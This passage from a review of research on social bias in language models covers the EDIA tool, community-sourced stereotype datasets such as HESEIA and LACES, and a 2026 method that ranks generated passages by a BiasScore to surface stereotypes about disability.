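Alonso Alemany and colleagues accept that two-ended scales are too simple for many biases. Combining two scales helps a little, and they say the sentence function overcomes the problem because it can compare any number of groups. They did not ensure that workshop participants were representative of the people they hope will use EDIA. Their team included social scientists, linguists and computer scientists, but nobody with a disability or without a university education. They designed and evaluated EDIA only in Spanish, although it also works in English.

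EDIA assesses bias but offers no way to correct it, as the May 2023 paper states. A+ Alliance nonetheless promotes the tool as a way to "debias the results".

The team also warns that users might take a result that shows no bias as proof that the model is free of that bias. The measures and benchmarks have known faults, and a result covers only the words or sentences that the user tried. The warning partly conflicts with the paper's rule that equal sentence scores mean no bias, although the rule applies only to the stereotypes in those sentences. It would be safer to say that the test found no difference.

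The team also worries that its argument could discourage computer scientists who have no access to discrimination experts. It concedes that technical research on metrics remains important and might not need such experts if reliable benchmarks are available. But Blodgett and colleagues had found serious faults in four of the main benchmarks, so this condition was hard to meet.

### Comparison with WordBias and the Language Interpretability Tool

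WordBias is the closest alternative to EDIA. It averages the embeddings in each of two word lists, then compares how close a word is to each average. It shows gender, religion, age, race and economic status side by side, and users can add more scales, whereas EDIA shows at most two at once. WordBias is no better than EDIA at handling more than two groups on one scale. Ghai and colleagues report that it places *asian* towards "white" because its race scale runs only from Black to white.

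WordBias requires no programming either, and the comparison table in the May 2023 paper lists it as needing no knowledge of language technology. EDIA's main advantage over it is therefore its additional features. EDIA shows how often words occur and in which sentences, and it can examine masked language models. The five professors who evaluated WordBias, two of them sociologists, had mostly asked for support for models like BERT. They gave their opinions after a demonstration, while EDIA's participants used the tool themselves.

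The Language Interpretability Tool lets users see where a model performs badly, change an input and compare the predictions of two models. These functions would help with the first part of Marilina's investigation, when she was looking for misrouted applications. EDIA cannot find these because it examines embeddings and language models, not the decisions of a finished system. The social scientists in the 2022 trial found the Language Interpretability Tool inspiring, but Alonso Alemany and colleagues say that it requires extensive knowledge of language technology. An office that wanted to connect biased associations to actual decisions would need both kinds of tool.

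### Availability and later use

The main public copy of EDIA, hosted on the code-sharing site Hugging Face, no longer appears to work. The full Spanish version, Via Libre's *edia_full_es*, was still running there in April 2025. By May 2026, the foundation's account listed the landing page as running but showed errors for all five displayed versions of the tool. The landing page also offers a copy on another host, CCAD, so EDIA may still be available there.

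The code has an open licence, so institutions can run their own copies. This may be preferable for confidential work, because the public version records users' queries. The EDIA project describes these records as anonymous and used only for research.

EDIA's known uses since 2023 have mostly been in teaching. *Sesgo en modelos de lenguaje y uso de las herramientas* (2023), from UTEC, a technological university in Uruguay, announced an online talk about the tool by Guido Ivetta of the Córdoba team for students and others at the university. In a related challenge, UTEC's *Ética en Inteligencia Artificial* required students to choose at least two possible biases that the tutorial videos did not cover, test them with EDIA and explain how they had found the most revealing words. Those explanations would provide part of the record of revisions that the method needs.

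A+ Alliance's *E.D.I.A* describes a further pilot phase, in which the team planned teaching materials for repeating the method in other languages and places. The project won one of five infrastructure awards from Mozilla's Data Futures Lab in 2024. A+ Alliance invited organisations, companies and governments to adopt EDIA, but neither A+ Alliance nor UTEC names one that has used the tool to check a product before release.

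## From 2024 to 2026: community-made data and bias in generated text

Maina, Alonso Alemany and colleagues published *Exploring Stereotypes and Biases in Language Technologies in Latin America* in August 2024, as a three-page article in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. Later papers by group members cite it for EDIA's method of ranking sentences by probability and as an example of collecting stereotypes from many participants. Alonso Alemany's colleagues later collected stereotypes on a larger scale for two datasets that she did not co-author.

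### HESEIA and LACES

The first dataset came from a five-month course for secondary-school teachers in Córdoba in 2024. Ivetta, Gomez and colleagues (2025) report in *HESEIA* that 370 teachers from 189 schools enrolled and 245 finished, after teaching lessons on AI stereotypes to 5,370 students. Teachers and students used EDIA to write a phrase with a gap, such as "los … manejan bien la plata" ("… handle money well"). They then listed groups to fill the gap, such as Argentines, Australians, poor people and millionaires, and labelled the types of bias involved.

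Ivetta and colleagues counted 46,499 sentences in their May 2025 preprint. The published paper and Fundación Vía Libre's *HESEIA Sentence Bias Dataset* (2026) both give 45,416. In the published paper, Ivetta and colleagues thank Alonso Alemany and Hernán Maina for designing and developing early versions of EDIA.

Ivetta and colleagues also asked four chat models whether each sentence expressed a stereotype. Gemini 1.5 Flash failed to recognise a stereotype in 53% of the HESEIA sentences, against 33% in a Spanish version of CrowS-Pairs, and the other three models also did worse on HESEIA. The researchers conclude that the models are less aware of the stereotypes in their dataset. But HESEIA does not label which sentences express a stereotype and which reverse one. In one example, the speaker asks how someone rich and from Argentina has never been to jail. A model may be right to answer that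 this sentence expresses no stereotype, so part of the gap could come from the mix of these two kinds of sentence.

The second dataset, LACES, links nationalities with attributes. Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)*. They collected 4,789 associations from 83 participants from 15 countries, at a workshop and an online hackathon. Each participant saw an existing pair, rated how well known it was in their region, and could add another attribute or nationality. New pairs went straight into the pool for others to rate.

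LACES seems to have been collected efficiently. About 30% of its attributes had no close match in five other datasets, compared with 28% for HESEIA, but it took about 300 hours of participants' time, while HESEIA took about 8,500. Many of the entries in LACES are harmless, though. Food is the largest topic, with 792 associations, and only 338 associations concern negative traits.

By contrast, Robles, Bernal and colleagues (2025) prepared all 4,156 Spanish prompts in *SESGO* themselves. They wrote 2,514 from sources such as popular sayings and social media posts, and adapted 1,642 from BBQ, an English benchmark. The prompts have known correct answers, which makes errors easy to count, but the researchers alone decided which stereotypes to test.

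None of these datasets covers disability well. SESGO leaves it out, LACES covers only nationality, and disability was the least explored type of bias in HESEIA. All three also depend on someone being able to state the stereotype beforehand. Alonso Alemany's next project was about disability, and about stereotypes that nobody had written down in advance.

### Why chat models need another method

EDIA uses numbers from inside a model, either word embeddings or the probabilities that BETO assigns to words. Companies often keep these numbers private for their chat models, and users see only the finished text. Developers also train these models to reject open prejudice, so asking direct questions reveals little about a model's biases.

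In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed that a direct test of bias can be misleading. When they gave GPT-4 questions from BBQ that lacked the information needed for an answer, it correctly indicated this 98% of the time. They then tested GPT-4 and seven other models indirectly, by asking them to write one of two group labels beside each word in a list. In one example, GPT-4 put "white" beside all eight positive words and "black" beside all eight negative ones. Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes. Among the health-related stereotypes, these associations were strongest for disability and age.

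They also tested GPT-4's decisions by having it write profiles of a young couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggest which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to give the management workshop to Ben, although it overwhelmingly disagreed with blunt statements such as "women are bad at managing people".

Bai and colleagues ran these tests in 2023 and 2024. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word task on newer models, using 15 of the stereotypes. Scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.59 when it answered at once and 0.18 when it reasoned first. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.46 with or without reasoning. Hidden associations therefore vary in strength among chat models, but they were still clear in the Llama model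 that the Córdoba researchers used.

The word task still needs lists prepared in advance, and few users would ask a chatbot to do it. In *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs*, Desimone and Alonso Alemany (2026) wanted to find bias in longer texts, such as stories or dialogues, without deciding beforehand which words would reveal it.

### From paired prompts to ranked passages

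An expert first names a social group and suggests situations in which a model might portray its members differently. Each situation becomes a minimal pair of prompts. In the researchers' example, one prompt asks for a story about Ana, a blind person who has a work meeting, and the other describes her as a person wearing glasses instead. CrowS-Pairs also used minimal pairs, but it compared the probabilities of two fixed sentences, whereas this method has the model write two open-ended stories.

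The two sets of stories matter because a word like *inspiring* looks harmless in any single story. It becomes suspicious if it appears mainly in stories about disabled people, especially if it replaces a word like *reliable*.

Next, software counts the expressions in both sets. Most multiword expressions are too rare to compare reliably, so the software groups their variants. It reduces each word to its dictionary form, or lemma, and ignores word order and function words such as *los* and *que*. "Enfrentado todos los obstáculos" ("faced all the obstacles") and "obstáculos que había enfrentado" ("obstacles that she had faced") count as the same expression. The software also skips any sequence that begins or ends with a function word, so it would count *amigos y familia* ("friends and family") but not *los amigos y* ("the friends and").

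The grouping is sometimes too crude. For example, it merges "determinación adecuada" ("adequate determination") with "determinación y el adecuado", which in one story comes from a phrase about determination and adequate support. Desimone and Alonso Alemany acknowledge such errors but consider them acceptable in exchange for more stable counts.

The software then calculates a BiasScore for each expression *w*:

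$$\text{BiasScore}(w)=\log\frac{a}{A}-\log\frac{b}{B}$$

Here *a* is the number of times the expression occurs in stories about the group of interest, *A* is the total number of expressions in those stories, and *b* and *B* are the same counts for the control group's stories. The formula comes from pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more often an expression occurs in one group's texts than in all the texts together. Subtracting the control group's value from the other group's cancels the expression's overall frequency and leaves a comparison of its rates in the two sets of stories.

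Suppose an expression accounts for 60 of the 100,000 expressions in the disability stories and 12 of the 80,000 in the control stories (invented figures). The rates are 0.0006 and 0.00015, so the expression is four times as frequent in the disability stories. Its BiasScore is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. Equal rates would give a score of 0, and a negative score means that the expression is more typical of the control stories.

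Some differences are expected. Stories about blind people will mention canes more often, and this doesn't indicate prejudice. The researchers therefore exclude a list of words for the disabilities themselves, and experts or people with lived experience can add others to the list, such as *sign language*. The researchers also exclude rare expressions. In the disability test, single words had to occur at least 40 times and expressions with four content words at least 10 times.

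Finally, the researchers dropped every expression that scored between −0.5 and 0.5. They chose this cut-off because the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.5 when they divided the texts at random. The cut-off is lenient, because about a third of the random scores would pass it if they followed a bell curve around zero. A score of −0.57 could therefore be due to chance, while a score of 3 is very unlikely to be.

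The last calculation selects passages for experts to read. A passage's score is the sum of the BiasScores of its expressions, excluding any expression that is part of a longer one already counted. The experts read the highest- and lowest-ranked passages and judge whether they could cause harm. The score is a sum rather than an average, so a passage with long sentences can rank high simply because it contains more expressions.

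### The test on stories about disability

Desimone and Alonso Alemany had Llama 3.3 70B write stories in Spanish about characters with disabilities, and control stories about characters without them. They took three-sentence passages from the disability stories, each with a disability term in the middle sentence. Both passages they print are therefore about disabled characters, and a negative score means that a passage resembles the control stories.

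In the high-scoring passage, Ana graduates and shows that anyone can overcome obstacles with determination and the right support. Her story becomes an inspiration to many people. In the negative one, Juan goes through a park in his wheelchair, enjoys the scenery and comes across other visitors. These are some of the expressions behind the two scores:

| Expression | Translation | BiasScore |
|---|---|---|
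| adecuado apoyo | adequate support | 4.42 |
| inclusivo y accesible | inclusive and accessible | 4.42 |
| cualquier persona puede superar | anyone can overcome | 3.38 |
| convirtió en una inspiración | turned into an inspiration | 1.57 |
| alcanzar sus metas | reach their goals | 1.00 |
| disfrutar del paisaje | enjoy the scenery | −0.57 |
| compartían risas | shared laughs | −0.97 |

Desimone and Alonso Alemany do not state the base of their logarithms. If they used natural logarithms, the score of 3.38 would mean that "cualquier persona puede superar" was about 29 times as frequent in the disability stories, and the score for "compartían risas" and its variants would mean that they were about 2.6 times as frequent in the control stories. With base 2, the figures would be about 10 and 2.

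The researchers identify the Ana passage as a possible case of "inspiration porn", a term for portrayals that turn disabled people's lives into uplifting lessons for others. A search for insults or negative emotions would miss this stereotype because it sounds like praise. The praise is harmful because it assumes that a disabled person's ordinary success is a triumph over the odds, and that her value lies in moving other people rather than in being good at her job. Such stories can also make exclusion look like a test of character, when a school or an employer could often remove the obstacle.

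The Ana passage is partly inspirational, but it credits support as well as determination, and it ends with her helping to make the world more accessible. Some disabled readers might welcome those parts and dislike the rest.

Desimone and Alonso Alemany contrast the everyday experiences in the Juan passage with the stress on individual effort in the other passage. But the people sharing laughs are friends Juan comes across in the park, and he does not join them in these three sentences. An expression typical of the control stories can therefore appear in a scene where a disabled man watches other people enjoy themselves. The score does not reflect this, so someone has to read the passage to notice it.

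### Weak points in the evidence

Four expressions in the Ana passage have the same score, 4.42, probably because of the method's rule for infinite values, although the researchers do not say so. If an expression never occurs in the control stories, the formula requires the logarithm of zero and the score becomes infinite. The researchers replace it with the largest finite score, ignoring the sign, among the expressions that passed the filters.

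This rule can strongly affect the ranking. If each of the 13 expressions listed for the Ana passage counts once, their scores total 29.4, and the four identical scores make up 60% of that. The rule also gives the same score to an expression that occurs 20 times in the disability stories and one that occurs 200 times, if neither occurs in the control stories. A common alternative is to add a small number, such as 0.5, to every count. With two sets of stories of equal size, those two expressions would then score about 3.7 and 6.0.

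The choice of control also matters, because a prompt that mentions Ana's blindness suggests a plot, while one that mentions glasses hardly does. Some of the inspirational language may therefore come from the model's tendency to build a story around any notable difficulty. Adding stories about people facing other difficulties, such as losing a job, would show how much of the pattern is specific to disability.

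Desimone and Alonso Alemany call the test a proof of concept, and it does show that the method can find a passage worth discussing. However, it covers one model and one social group, and they give two example passages without reporting how many stories the model wrote. They interpret the passages themselves and do not report showing them to a panel of discrimination experts or disabled people. It is therefore unknown whether such readers would agree about the harm, or how often high-ranked passages are harmful. The researchers could find out by asking readers to judge a mix of high-ranked and randomly chosen passages without telling them which were which.

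### The expert's new role

With EDIA, experts wrote word lists, revised them and interpreted the results. In the 2026 method, they suggest groups and situations at the start, judge passages at the end, and may also help decide which expressions to filter out. Software does the systematic searching in between, so that experts "just need to exercise their judgement", as Desimone and Alonso Alemany put it.

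This change reduces one of EDIA's main risks, that users will adjust their lists until the result matches what they already believe. The telling expressions now come from the stories, so an expert cannot easily steer them. Someone could still keep trying new situations until one produced the expected stereotype.

The researchers add that the method costs less than studying harm where people use a system and can be applied before release. This fits the team's earlier call for checks before products reach the public.

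But the experts lose some independence. The 2022 proposal was meant to let them work without a programmer, and EDIA's web interface partly achieved this. Desimone and Alonso Alemany do not describe an interface for the new method, and someone with technical skills has to generate the stories, group the expressions and set the thresholds. These steps determine which passages the experts see.

Desimone and Alonso Alemany note that bias can take the form of omission, for example if a model rarely gave disabled characters a promotion or a romance. Expressions about promotions would then have negative BiasScores, but experts who read only the top-ranked passages from the disability stories would not notice that these expressions were missing. The experts would also need to see the list of expressions typical of the control stories, and preferably some complete stories from both sets.
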